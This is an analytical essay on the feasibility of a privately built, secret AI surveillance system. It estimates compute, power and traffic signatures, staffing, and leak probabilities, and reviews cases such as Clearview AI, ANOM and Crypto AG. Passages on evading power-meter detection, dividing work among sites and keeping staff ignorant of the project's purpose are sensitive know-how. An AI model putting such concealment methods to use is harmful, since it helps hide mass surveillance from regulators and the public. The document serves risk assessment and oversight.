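Most research on hidden data centres is about training, because treaty proposals aim to stop people from creating more dangerous models. Parshall's figure of 20,000 chips, for example, is the number needed to train a model with $10^{27}$ calculations in about two years. A surveillance project can skip training by downloading an open-weight model. It then needs chips only to run the model, and can add them as it collects more messages.

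Running a model is also easier to divide among sites than training one. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates, so developers prefer to put them in one building. Even training methods designed for scattered sites require each site to hold a full copy of the model and share its changes from time to time. When the job is to read messages, each server can process its own batch and contact the others only to store the results.

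Training a model and running one also use power differently. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that power readings showing this rhythm could be used to distinguish training from running a model. A surveillance system and an ordinary chatbot would both lack the rhythm, so a regulator with a meter on the building could confirm that the owner was running models but could not tell whose messages the models were processing.

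A surveillance system would receive a constant flow of data, a trace that a hidden training run mostly lacks. At 300 bytes each, WhatsApp's written messages would arrive at about 4 gigabits a second, which a single data-centre connection can carry. Recordings of all the calls and voice notes would add about 200 gigabits a second. A network provider would notice that much traffic but might assume it was video. A messaging company that analysed messages in its own data centres might not need an outside connection.

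### How quickly Colossus went up, and who noticed

Musk's AI company, xAI, has shown how fast a rich owner can build. In 2024 it turned a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. xAI says it had 100,000 H100 chips running after 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. Within about four months, then, it had more than three times as many chips as a universal system might need. Most large sites take longer, from just over a year to about 3.6 years between the start of construction and operation, according to Epoch AI data reported in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). xAI saved much of that time by using an existing building.

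Colossus was never a secret. The local chamber of commerce announced it in June 2024, before the chips were running, and Musk publicised their number. But outsiders soon found gas turbines that xAI had not advertised, which it had brought in because the local grid could not supply enough power at first. In August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, complained to the county health department that at least 18 turbines were on the site without air-pollution permits. Local officials had treated them as temporary equipment that didn't need permits. The group's aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35 turbines, while xAI had applied for permits for 15. Thermal images then showed that at least 33 of them were hot.

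Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an owner who generates power on site can avoid attracting the electricity company's attention, but turbines this large are noisy, hot and polluting. They also leave public records, including air-quality permits. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, found that these permits often list each turbine's model and capacity, which reveals more about a data centre's power supply than its press releases do. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI used turbine permits, land-use maps and images of cooling equipment to estimate that Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio drew 691 megawatts and had cost $18 billion.

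Investigators worked out how much power Colossus could generate and how much pollution it might cause, but their methods could not have revealed what its chips were calculating. *Largest AI Data Center* notes that even the number of chips is known mainly because xAI disclosed it. At most other sites, Epoch AI has to estimate the number.

A universal system would be much smaller than Colossus. At 49 megawatts, it might not need turbines, but it would need a large grid connection, which the electricity company would have to know about in advance. Neighbours might complain about the noise, but they would have little reason to suspect surveillance if the owner said the building served an AI company.

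### Renting or using chips already owned

Renting chips would save construction time and attract little attention. Five US companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and they rent much of it out. Most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. At $3 an hour each, 30,000 chips would cost about $65 million a month, around 5 percent of what Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing power.

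The disadvantage of renting chips is that the provider keeps records of who pays, how many chips the customer uses, how busy they are and how much data goes in and out. The provider usually doesn't examine the data itself, but it could save the records and give them to investigators. Most providers would also want to know something about a new customer who asked for 30,000 chips. Dividing the work among several providers would make each contract less conspicuous but leave records with more companies.

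Someone who already owns an AI company doesn't need to rent or build a data centre. *AI data centers will need huge amounts of power* (2025), which summarises Epoch AI's data, projected that xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. A universal system would use about 2 percent of that, which is likely to be less than the error in an outsider's estimate of the site's capacity. The social-network version of an owner's system needs six servers. Nobody could detect six servers among thousands from satellite images or electricity readings, so the evidence would be in the company's records of who uses which machines and in what the maintenance staff remember.

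## How many people it takes and whether they would keep the secret

Anyone who knows what a surveillance system is for can tell a reporter. The owner can reduce this risk by telling fewer people, and AI makes that easier because it does work that used to need staff. An owner's system might need only about ten people who know its purpose, but a universal system would probably need hundreds.

### Messaging services with fifty employees

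Very small teams have run communications services used by hundreds of millions of people. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, the service had 450 million users and 32 engineers and handled 50 billion messages a day, according to *WhatsApp Milestone* by Sequoia Capital, an investor in WhatsApp. The support team was even smaller, and nobody worked in marketing or public relations. Quartz's *Are WhatsApp's 55 employees millionaires now?* puts the total staff at 55.

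Telegram also had a small staff for its size, with about 50 employees and 950 million monthly users in 2024, according to Sherwood News' *Telegram*. Pavel Durov, its founder and sole owner, says in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Pavel Durov* that the core engineering team has about 40 people, who maintain almost 100,000 servers. Durov sometimes refuses to let engineers hire help, which forces them to automate the work. He also considers a small staff safer because "humans are attack vectors".

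These numbers exclude people at other companies. WhatsApp rented its servers, so the hosting company's technicians replaced broken parts. A small staff can also be a weakness. When Durov said in 2024 that Telegram had about 30 engineers, security experts called this a red flag, according to ITC.ua's *Durov boasts that Telegram employs about 30 engineers*. One of them, Matthew Green, said that Telegram holds a huge number of chats without end-to-end encryption. A surveillance system would be at least as attractive to hackers, and a break-in could expose it even if every employee kept the secret.

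In some ways a surveillance system is easier to run than a messaging service like WhatsApp. It has one customer, needs no phone apps, and can tolerate a day's outage. But the difficult parts are getting the data and making sense of it, which WhatsApp's engineers never had to do.

### How much of the work AI agents can do

AI agents can now write most of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. They nearly did, but it took ten months. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI tools and kept rising with practice. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90 percent of its code changes to AI. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. The company did not limit spending on AI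 tools, so He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound for the industry.

When developers write more code, they don't release proportionally more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers, found that AI tools raised the number of code changes by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. People still had to test, merge and release the software. The paper estimates the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which is so far below 1 that extra AI work does little to make up for a shortage of human work.

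If AI doubles each engineer's output, 16 people could do the work of WhatsApp's 32, or about 25 people if it adds only 30 percent. Sixteen is probably closer for a surveillance system, because much of the human work that Demirer and colleagues describe goes into polishing software for the market. Both studies also cover older models than those available in late 2026.

Outside programming, AI replaces fewer people. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent, running Anthropic's Fable 5, succeeded on 16.1 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent eight months earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An agent that falls short may still do most of a project, so the index understates how much labour AI saves.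 But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that such tests use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks. Even a high score would not show that AI could do a whole job.

Some of the work would still need people:

- **Contracts.** A data broker, landlord or bank wants a named person who can sign and take legal responsibility. An AI agent can find the brokers and draft the emails, but a human has to be the customer.
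- **Physical work.** Somebody has to install servers, replace failed chips and let the electrician in.
- **Access inside other firms.** A phone company's engineer who copies traffic for an outsider risks prison, and would probably want to deal with a person.

AI may take over other steps in time. Mert Demirer expects it to handle bottlenecks that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). But an owner's system depends heavily on institutional knowledge, such as which server holds the direct messages and which colleague gets an alert when someone copies them.

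### Who does the work and who knows its purpose

Most people who work on a secret project don't need to know what it is for. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. *Life* magazine estimated in 1945 that no more than a few dozen of them knew its full meaning, and that perhaps a thousand others knew it involved atoms.

The same division would work well for an open-data system. Staff who buy phone locations and clean up company registers could believe that they work for a marketing or risk-analysis firm, because most of their work would look the same if they did. The division would work less well for an owner's system, because an engineer who copies private messages to a separate set of computers can see what is being copied. In a universal system, every accomplice inside a phone company would know enough to expose at least part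 of it.

Rough staffing estimates for the three versions, assuming that AI agents write most of the code, might look like this:

| Function | Open-data system | Owner's system | Universal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the data | 15 | 2 | 400 |
| Engineering | 15 | 8 | 60 |
| Running the computers | 5 | 4 | 80 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 40 |
| Legal and finance | 10 | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 600 |
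| Know the purpose | 10 | 10 | 500 |

The figure of 400 assumes two accomplices at each of 200 phone, internet and app companies. It is the least certain and most important number in the table. An operator who hacked those companies and their users instead might need fewer than a hundred people, but security researchers would then be the most likely to expose the secret.

People who were never told the secret can also discover it. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, discusses three famous scandals, including the NSA's PRISM programme, and cites the philosopher M Dentith's observation that none of the whistleblowers had been part of the conspiracy. All three worked for the organisation or on its behalf, and found out what others there were doing. At a social network, any engineer who could look up why a server was reading the message database could find out in the same way.

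AI may reduce the number of such discoveries, because developers often learn what a colleague's code does by reviewing it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes per human reviewer doubled, automated reviews came to outnumber human ones, and a larger share of the human reviews were approvals without comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use. But this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active developers.

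### Grimes's model of leaks

The best-known attempt to calculate how long a group can keep a secret is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that claims such as a faked moon landing would require an impossible amount of silence. The model assumes that one leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose a conspiracy. If N people know the secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year, the probability of exposure within t years is

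$$L=1-e^{-t\left(1-(1-p)^{N}\right)}$$

The term $(1-p)^N$ is the chance that nobody leaks in a year. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one leak, which the model uses as the average number of leaks per year.

To estimate p, which is the leak rate, Grimes used three secrets that came out. He assumed that each had at least a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it happened, then solved for p:

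$$p=1-\left(1-\frac{\ln 2}{t}\right)^{1/N}$$

| Case | People assumed | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Faulty forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest rate, about four in a million, to give the supposed conspirators the best chance of keeping the secret. Even at that rate, a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 has a 95 percent chance of exposure within 3.7 years in his model.

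### What is wrong with the model

Within days, readers found a mathematical error. Grimes had also modelled groups that shrink as their members die, and for these groups the probability that the secret had already come out rose for some years and then fell. A reader who signed as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that this is impossible, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. The formula had applied the leak rate of the final, smaller group to the whole period.

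Grimes thanked the reader the same morning and later published a fix. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, adds up the risk over time as the group changes:

$$L=1-\exp\left(-\int_0^t\left[1-(1-p)^{N(s)}\right]ds\right)$$

He pointed out that his conclusions were based on groups of constant size, which the error did not affect. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, the journalist Robbins (2017) accepted this but thought little remained of the paper except a standard probability curve with implausible numbers in it. The journal's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that applying familiar mathematics to a new subject is still worthwhile.

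The corrected model has another problem. It caps the average number of leaks at one per year, so even if a billion people knew a secret, the chance of exposure after two years would be at most 86 percent. The results therefore depend on the unit of time. In the 2016 paper, a secret kept by 714,000 drug-company employees has a 95 percent chance of exposure after 3.2 years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) converts the same leak rate to weeks, and a secret kept by 886,640 employees reaches 95 percent after 45 weeks. Most of the difference comes from switching from years to weeks.

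The leak rate itself is even more doubtful. It is based on only three cases, and the FBI figure is about 60 times the other two. The numbers of participants are guesses. For PRISM, Grimes counted everyone at the NSA, but Robbins thinks the real number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. Grimes acknowledged that he was probably counting far too many people, but he did so on purpose, because a larger group lowers the estimated chance that any one member will leak.

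The sample also contains no secrets that were kept. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to the "toupee fallacy", the belief that all toupees look bad, held by someone who never notices the good ones. Hagen makes the same objection and adds that nobody can count the secrets that were never discovered. Grimes conceded that using exposed cases might make his leak rate too high, but he thought his other assumptions more than offset this, since even small conspiracies such as Watergate have come out quickly.

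Grimes is probably right that a leak rate of four in a million is too low for the people who knew these secrets. A low rate makes sense for debunking the theory that the moon landings were faked, because it strengthens his argument, but it makes a real project look far too easy to keep secret.

### A more realistic leak rate

A simpler formula avoids the problem with units:

$$P=1-(1-p)^{N\times t}$$

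Here P is the probability of at least one leak, and N × t is the number of person-years for which people know the secret. Over two years, it gives these results:

| People who know | Leak rate 0.0004% a year (Grimes) | Leak rate 0.1% a year | Leak rate 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008% | 2% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.04% | 10% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.4% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 86% | Over 99.9% |

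At Grimes's rate, almost any project could stay secret for two years. At 1 percent a year, even 50 people probably couldn't manage it.

Better guesses about how many people knew the secrets give a leak rate between these. The FBI case involved 28 hair analysts, and using that number instead of 500 in Grimes's equation raises the leak rate to about 0.4 percent a year. If 300 people understood PRISM, its rate was about 0.04 percent. A closer comparison is Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was secretly developing for China. The Intercept exposed it in August 2018, about 16 months after work began, and reported that a few hundred employees knew about it. If 300 knew, and the project had a 50 percent chance of being exposed by then, the leak rate was about 0.2 percent a year. All these secrets came out, so the true average for secret projects could be lower.

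The rate also depends on what a leaker stands to gain or lose. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) models an insider who leaks only if the expected payoff is positive. The payoff depends on whether a journalist trusts the insider, whether the public takes the insider's side, and whether the tools that protect the insider's identity work. The leak fails if the person it exposes is powerful enough to force the journalist to stay silent.

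By this reasoning, a billionaire's employees have more reason to leak than the NSA's. The billionaire can sue them and end their careers but can't charge them with espionage, and in some countries whistleblower laws would protect them. Much of the public would probably take their side, because the system would be spying on the public. But employees who had helped intercept messages illegally would be admitting to a crime by leaking. High pay would also discourage leaks, and the owner could use the system to search employees' private messages for signs of disloyalty.

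People also have to believe a leak. Hagen lists several apparent confessions to famous crimes, including the assassination of John F. Kennedy, that never settled the matter. Someone who exposed an owner's system could offer much better proof by showing a reporter the reporter's own private messages. Exposing an open-data system would be harder, because its data would look much like any large data broker's.

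It therefore seems reasonable to assume that each person who knows the purpose has a 0.1 to 1 percent chance of leaking it each year. Over two years, the chance of at least one leak would be 2 to 18 percent for the ten such people in an owner's system and at least 63 percent for the 500 in a universal system.

These figures leave out colleagues who might find out by accident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 other employees each have a 0.02 percent chance per year of discovering an owner's system and exposing it. If the ten insiders have a leak rate of 1 percent, the total risk over two years rises from 18 to 33 percent:

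$$1-(0.99)^{10\times2}\times(0.9998)^{500\times2}\approx0.33$$

The formula also assumes that people leak independently. But one event could make many of them consider leaking at once, for example if the owner used the system to blackmail somebody they admired.

### Why a short deadline helps

Because the formula multiplies people by years, finishing in half the time reduces the risk as much as halving the team. Hiring gradually also reduces it. If a project hires 50 people at an even pace over two years, they know the secret for a total of 50 person-years, compared with 100 if they all start on the first day. At a leak rate of 1 percent per person per year, this lowers the chance of a leak from 63 to 39 percent. Firing people doesn't help, since former employees still know the secret and may be angrier.

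Whistleblowers can also take longer than two years to go public. The FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to superiors from 1992 and exposed the faulty forensics only in 1998. Peter Buxtun of the US Public Health Service raised concerns about the Tuskegee study in the 1960s, but the public didn't hear about the study until 1972. An employee who complained to a manager first might still be waiting for an answer when a two-year project finished. Leaks can happen sooner, as with Dragonfly, especially at a company where employees are used to arguing about ethics.

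Hagen notes that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, because exposure comes too late to undo what they achieved. That may be true of a person who wants to win one election or takeover battle, but anyone who wants to keep using the system risks exposure for as long as it runs. If each person who knows the secret has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it each year, a group of 50 has a 22 percent chance of a leak over five years.

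### The debate over secret AI projects

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a company could keep AGI secret, meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects a company that builds it to hide it for some months, with only a few teams, senior managers and security staff knowing. He guessed that companies already wait three to nine months before announcing a new capability. Once AI does most of the research, only a few dozen people might be left to judge whether the new systems are safe, far fewer than the number of engineers Dragonfly needed.

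People who doubt that such a project could stay secret point out that an AI company may need millions of customers to improve its models and impress investors, and that its data centres are visible from space. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out. AI companies also have hundreds of employees who are used to talking fairly freely about their work. People who think the secret could be kept reply that an AI workforce would weaken this last objection most, because AI agents don't go home or meet reporters, and a company can record everything they write and delete their memory of it. The company could also move the employees most likely to object onto other projects.

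Most of these objections are weaker for a surveillance system. It can run on open-weight models, so it doesn't need customers' data for training. A billionaire can fund it without investors, and outsiders who see the data centre won't learn what it is for. But a universal surveillance system needs access to hundreds of companies, whereas an AGI project can do nearly all of its work inside one.

A private surveillance project would also lack political protection. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to tell the White House about it, because a president who already knows is more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor than to shut the project down. The owner of a surveillance system could hardly tell the White House, because the system would be reading government officials' messages too. If the owner did win a president's support, the project would no longer be private.

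### Secrecy and bad judgement

Kokotajlo's main worry is that a small secret group will make bad technical decisions. Its members have reasons to believe their system is safe, and they can't ask many outsiders because each one might leak the secret. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, where physicists had to work out among themselves whether the first bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. He wants AI companies to publish their safety arguments and let thousands of outside researchers test their models, which he thinks would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem.

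The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued more broadly in 1989 that secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. Anyone can point out a mistake in open science, even one that embarrasses powerful people, but in a secret project the same dispute tends to become a political fight, which the more senior person usually wins. Secrecy also hides waste and corruption, which he believed get worse with time. He thought secrecy could still work well for a few years in an organisation with open habits, as it did in the Manhattan Project. His essay offers little evidence that secret organisations decline over the long term, and the NSA has done advanced work in secret for decades without obviously getting worse at it.

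A two-year project would probably end before much decay of this kind set in, but the lack of outside criticism would hurt it from the start. Ordinary software improves because customers complain about it, but the people a secret surveillance system misidentifies don't know it exists. Only a few well-paid employees could correct its mistakes, and they may hesitate to tell the owner that the system has flagged the wrong person, particularly if the owner already disliked that person.

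## Secret surveillance systems that were built, and how they were exposed

A leak formula's result depends heavily on the assumed leak rate, so real cases are a useful check. Five are documented well enough to show who paid, how long the secret lasted and what ended it. Clearview AI and First Wap were private companies. The FBI ran ANOM, the CIA and West German intelligence owned Crypto AG, and the CIA used the billionaire Howard Hughes as cover for a ship built to salvage a submarine.

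### Clearview AI

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. A customer uploads a photo of a stranger and gets back other photos of the same face, with links to the source pages, which often include the person's name. Clearview is the closest precedent for an open-data system, because a small private team built it from public data without government backing.

Hoan Ton-That, an app developer, and Richard Schwartz, a former adviser to Rudy Giuliani, registered Clearview AI in February 2017 under the name Smartcheckr, according to BuzzFeed News. Ton-That developed the tools for copying photos from websites, with help from a couple of engineers, and Schwartz covered the running costs. The billionaire Peter Thiel, who sat on Facebook's board, invested $200,000. The company first advertised a database of "millions" of faces, then one of a billion, and by January 2020 it claimed more than 3 billion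 photos from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and other sites. Its latest funding round had raised $7 million, according to Biometric Update, which is about one seven-thousandth of a $50 billion fortune.

Clearview hid its existence from the public but not from possible customers and investors. It had a bare-bones website and no social media accounts, and the founders' profiles disappeared from the internet. Rich people were already trying out the app. The Irish Times' *Clearview* describes how John Catsimatidis, the billionaire owner of a grocery chain, saw his daughter with an unfamiliar man in a New York restaurant in October 2018. Catsimatidis had a waiter take a photo, and the app identified the man. The couple could not work out how he had done it. Catsimatidis also used Clearview to watch for shoplifters in one of his shops.

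Parts of the secret came out early but did Clearview little harm. In April 2018 a white nationalist blogger posted documents in which a Smartcheckr contractor had offered "extreme opposition research" to a far-right candidate for Congress. Ton-That says that the company did not authorise the offer and that the technology it described did not exist. By August 2019 about 200 agencies were using Clearview, according to police records obtained by MuckRock, a site for public-records requests. Many officers must have known about the app by then, but no newspaper had written about it.

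A routine records request exposed Clearview. In July 2019 Freddy Martinez, an analyst at the transparency group Open the Government, asked the Atlanta police for documents about face recognition. His request, *Facial Recognition* (2019), covered three other suppliers by name and any other company whose services the police were using or considering. In November Atlanta sent him files that included a confidential memo in which Clearview's lawyer assured police forces that using the app was legal. The memo soon reached Kashmir Hill, a reporter at *The New York Times*, as Hill recounts in *I'd never seen such an audacious attack on anonymity before*.

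Clearview noticed Hill's investigation through its own app. She asked police officers to run her photo, and company representatives then phoned the officers to ask whether they were talking to the media. The New York Times published *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* on 18 January 2020, almost three years after the founders registered Smartcheckr.

The websites that Clearview had copied from responded publicly only after that. *Clearview AI and Facial Recognition* (Schneier, 2020) notes that Twitter demanded within days that the company stop. Facebook and Google sent similar letters. In February hackers stole Clearview's client list, and Apple removed its app for breaking the rules on business software, according to Fortune (2020). The clients included Walmart and the NBA. EPIC (2020), a US privacy group, put the total at more than 2,200 agencies and companies in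 27 countries.

European regulators have since fined Clearview about €96 million. Italy, Greece and France each imposed €20 million in 2022, France added €5.2 million when the company did not comply, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. Britain's fine of £7.5 million is still in dispute. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview denies monitoring anyone's behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business. In the United States, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling its face database to most private companies. In a separate class-action settlement, approved in 2025, it promised class members a 23 percent stake in the company, then worth about $52 million, because it could not afford a large cash payment.

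None of this has stopped Clearview. The Czech article *60 miliard tváří* (Vlačihová) puts the number of faces in its database at 60 billion, 20 times the 2020 figure, and concludes that Europe's attempt to enforce its privacy law against the company is going badly. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs was using the app in 2026, months before it published a notice seeking accounts. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a prototype the company has built that starts from a face and automatically researches the person's background and associates, and an open-data system would need this kind of synthesis.

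### ANOM and Crypto AG

ANOM and Crypto AG both sold real products to customers who wanted secrecy. Customers knew the businesses existed, but not that their purpose was to let somebody else read the messages.

ANOM made phones with an encrypted messaging app and sold them to criminals. In 2018 the FBI shut down Phantom Secure, a similar service, and a developer working on its successor offered the unfinished product to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence. The FBI paid this informant about $180,000, including expenses. Engineers added a hidden function that sent a copy of every message to a server the police could read. Testing began in Australia that October with about 50 phones, so the system was ready to test within months.

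Few people knew that the FBI was behind ANOM. The informant introduced the phones to trusted distributors, who believed they were selling a secure product and recruited others. Developers worked on the app without knowing of the FBI's role. Users paid for the surveillance through their subscriptions. By June 2021, ANOM had supplied more than 12,000 phones to criminal groups in over 100 countries, and police had collected 27 million messages. WhatsApp carries that many in about 16 seconds, based on the earlier estimate of 150 billion a day.

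The police revealed the operation themselves after two years and eight months, when they arrested more than 800 people around the world. They were lucky that it wasn't exposed earlier. In March 2021 an anonymous blogger examined an ANOM phone's connections, found that it contacted IP addresses in the United States, Australia and allied countries, and called the product a scam. The blogger later deleted the post, and people kept using the phones.

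Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company for $5.75 million (a little under $50 million in today's money) and rigged many of the machines so that they could easily decrypt the messages. Each agency held half the shares from June 1970, and the CIA owned the whole company from 1994, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. The agencies did not have to build a system from nothing, because the company already had products, customers and a cooperative arrangement with American intelligence.

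By 1975, under its secret owners, the company had more than 250 employees and over three times its 1970 sales, according to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century*, a reprint of a *Washington Post* investigation. The owners used intermediaries to hide the purchase from nearly all the staff, according to Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, who count over sixty customer countries. Daily Sabah (2020) reports about 120. The operation missed two of the governments that interested the CIA most, the Soviet Union and China, because they never bought the machines.

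Employees sometimes worked out the secret. One engineer, Peter Frutiger, fixed weaknesses in machines that Syria was using, and the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages. The chief executive fired him in 1977, which infuriated the CIA because it would have preferred to keep him on the payroll and quiet, according to The News International. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman who knew nothing about the CIA's role, and held him for nine months. After his release he told reporters about his suspicions, and by 1995 newspapers had published detailed evidence that the machines were rigged.

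Several countries stopped buying from Crypto AG, but others carried on. Proof came only in February 2020, almost 50 years after the purchase, when journalists obtained the CIA's internal history of the operation. By then the company had broken up. Schneier wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) that experts had known about the rigging for years and that only the documents were new.

State backing helped both operations in ways that money could not have. The FBI and its partners could read ANOM's messages under court orders, and a European country collected the messages and passed them on under a legal assistance treaty. Police also shut down ANOM's competitors, which sent customers its way. Active use tripled after police acted against a rival, Sky Global, in March 2021. For Crypto AG, the NSA supplied the mathematics and, more importantly, the listening stations, because a rigged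 cipher machine is useless to an owner who can't intercept the messages it encrypts. Both governments could also treat anyone who exposed the operation as a criminal.

A billionaire who already owned a messaging service would not need listening stations, because the messages arrive at the company's own computers. In that respect, the system would be easier to run than the Crypto AG operation. But its staff would have no court order to justify the surveillance.

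### First Wap

First Wap, the Jakarta-based company whose software tracked people in over 160 countries, was private from the start. Josef Fuchs, an Austrian who had worked for Siemens, incorporated it in 1999. It first sold marketing messages, then moved into phone tracking in the early 2000s. Customers, some of whom bought through resellers, paid for its growth. Its size is uncertain. Jobstreet's *First Wap* lists 51 to 100 employees, while EMIS, a business-data provider, lists 101 to 500.

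The company's existence was public, and it had a respectable business in mobile messaging, but it sold its tracking product, Altamides, at trade fairs closed to journalists. Amnesty International's *Europe* (2025) points out that Indonesia also has fewer restrictions on exporting surveillance tools than European countries do. Lighthouse Reports' *Surveillance Secrets* found that the company had thrived for two decades without the bad publicity that its larger competitors received. Its sales director told undercover reporters that those competitors had become too well known, which he said was "not good," according to the *Der Spiegel* article published by the European Press Prize.

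In spring 2024, a reporter found an archive of 1.5 million tracking records on the deep web, the part of the internet that search engines don't cover. Most dated from 2007 to 2014. The records gave phone numbers but no names, and more than ten reporters spent months identifying the owners of about 1,500 numbers, according to Lighthouse Reports' account of the method. In June 2025, two reporters posed as middlemen at a trade fair in Prague and filmed First Wap's executives discussing a sale that might breach sanctions. The story came out that October. First Wap denies any illegal activity and attributes the recorded remarks to misunderstandings.

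The archive shows that private individuals had access to this technology too. One woman's stalker tracked her for ten months, including on a holiday in Goa. Somebody made nearly 1,000 successful searches for the phones of more than 20 current or former Red Bull employees, mostly executives at its media subsidiary. The archive doesn't show who was responsible, and Red Bull said it had no documents indicating that the company knew about the searches. Most of the targets *Der Spiegel* and its partners contacted were surprised, because the tracking left no trace on their phones.

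### Howard Hughes and the Glomar Explorer

In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles and code equipment sank in the Pacific, in water almost five kilometres deep. The CIA wanted to lift it without the Soviet Union noticing, so it needed an enormous ship with a claw and a cover story for the ship. The agency persuaded Howard Hughes, one of the richest people in the world, to let it use his name. His company announced that the ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, would mine metals from the seabed.

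Hughes was a good choice because he was known for secrecy and odd, expensive projects, and he owned his company outright, so no shareholders would ask about the profits. The mining story was convincing enough that other companies became more interested in seabed mining. The government paid for everything, about $350 million according to press reports in 1975. The project took around five years from planning to the recovery attempt in summer 1974. A crew of about 180 raised part of the submarine while Soviet ships watched from nearby.

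The secret began to come out after burglars stole files from one of Hughes's offices in Los Angeles in June 1974. His staff thought that a memo about the submarine might be among them. The police and the FBI searched for the files, and rumours reached reporters. The *Los Angeles Times* published an incomplete story in February 1975. The CIA's director persuaded other editors to wait, but the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the story in March, and the government abandoned a second attempt to recover the rest of the submarine. Los Angeles County then tried to tax the ship as Hughes's property, and the government had to declare that it owned the ship.

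The Glomar Explorer is relevant even though it did not monitor communications, because outsiders accepted a billionaire's unusual interests as the explanation for a huge ship. A data centre would need much less explanation today.

| | Clearview AI | ANOM | Crypto AG | First Wap | Glomar Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Founders and investors, then customers | FBI and partners; users | CIA and BND; customers | Customers | CIA |
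| Staff | A few people at first | Small company, plus police | Over 250 by 1975 | Between 51 and 500 | About 180 at sea, many more ashore |
| Time to build | About three years to reach 3 billion photos | Months, from an unfinished product | Already operating when bought | A few years | About five years |
| Reach | Public photos, worldwide | 12,000 phones | 60 to 120 countries | 14,000 known phone numbers | One submarine |
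| Kind of secrecy | Existence | Purpose | Purpose | Purpose, plus a low profile | Purpose |
| How long it lasted | Almost 3 years | 2 years 8 months | 25 years to strong evidence, 50 to proof | About 20 years | About 5 years |
| What ended it | Records request | Police announcement | Salesman's suspicions, then a CIA history | Archive and undercover reporters | Burglary and reporters |

### What gave them away

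Documents did the most to expose these systems. Reporters obtained Clearview's legal memo, the CIA's history of Crypto AG and First Wap's tracking records, and the Glomar cover story began to fail merely because a memo might have been missing. The records that reporters obtained existed because police wanted legal reassurance, the CIA wanted to remember what it had done, and First Wap's software logged its searches. A billionaire could do without an official history, but an AI surveillance system would be hard to run without logs, and a list of the owner's questions would probably be the most incriminating of its records.

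The two private companies were exposed mainly because they needed customers. Clearview had to tell police forces what it could do, and those forces had to keep records of their dealings with it. First Wap's executives had to talk to strangers at trade fairs, one of whom had a hidden camera. A person who paid for a system and kept it for private use would have no customers, and so would avoid the main cause of exposure in the cases closest to this one. They would still have suppliers, such as data brokers, whose records could expose the buyer just as police records exposed Clearview.

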